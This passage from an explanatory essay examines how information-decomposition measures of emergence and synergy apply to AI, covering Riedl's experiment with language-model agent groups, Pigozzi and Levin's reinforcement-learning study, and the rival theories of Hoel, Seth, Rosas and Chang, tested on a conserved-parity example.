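Researchers have since applied the theory to artificial intelligence. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes an experiment by Christoph Riedl in which groups of ten language-model agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the size of their group or one another's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Ψ was significantly above zero, as was a measure of synergy between pairs of agents. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups did better when they had both, with agents who took different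 roles but pursued the same goal.

The result for pairs needs the same caution as the one for attention heads, because both definitions of redundancy that Riedl used can make steady but unrelated activity look synergistic. Riedl's further check, which accounts for each agent's tendency to repeat itself, makes it less likely that this explains the result.

The same paper argues that people and AI systems can produce synergy together, because people improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone. It says that knowledge a person already had, but expressed only when the AI prompted it, is synergistic by definition. That follows from the formal definition if one measures only the person's answers, but it makes synergy much broader than the creation of new knowledge.

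In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) trained networks by reinforcement learning on six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Causal emergence early in training predicted the final reward better than standard measures of the networks' internal activity. To make the calculation manageable, they divided 64 internal units into two groups, averaged each group and treated the averages as Gaussian. Those steps would remove almost any parity among the units, so the result concerns milder forms of synergy. *DIPHINE* (2026) proposes a neural-network estimator for the 16 amounts, which might eventually make the Gaussian assumption unnecessary.

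### Rival theories disagree about parity

Some other theories of emergence don't treat conserved parity as higher-level. In Erik Hoel's original theory, a feature is emergent if it determines its own future more strongly than the full state determines the full future, when every starting state is equally likely. Conserved parity doesn't qualify because the strength is 1 bit in both cases. Anil Seth's theory requires a feature to help predict its own future even for someone who knows the present state of all the parts. Parity fails this test because the state of the parts already determines it.

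Hoel's theory requires the analyst to choose beforehand how to simplify the system, and *Emergence* (2025) presents Rosas's approach as a response to this problem. Rosas and colleagues also object to treating all starting states as equally likely, as Hoel does, because this can give weight to transitions that the system never makes. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), which revises Hoel's theory, objects that mutual information depends on how often each state occurs in the data, whereas causation shouldn't.

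Rosas and colleagues had already partly answered this. They claim only that a feature has predictive power when the data are purely observational, and their formulas also work on data from experiments in which researchers set the starting states. This seems a fair defence of the mathematics, but it makes "causal emergence" a misleading name for most applications, which use observational data.

A further approach, by Acer Chang and colleagues, comes closest to natural latents across time. It looks for a feature that contains everything the present state reveals about that feature's future. Conserved parity meets this condition, as does any exact natural latent between successive states. Their other conditions concern a system's environment, which the parity example lacks. *Causal Emergence 2.0* argues that being self-contained in this way isn't enough, and gives an example of a high-level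 description that is fully consistent with the lower-level details but adds nothing to the system's causal workings.
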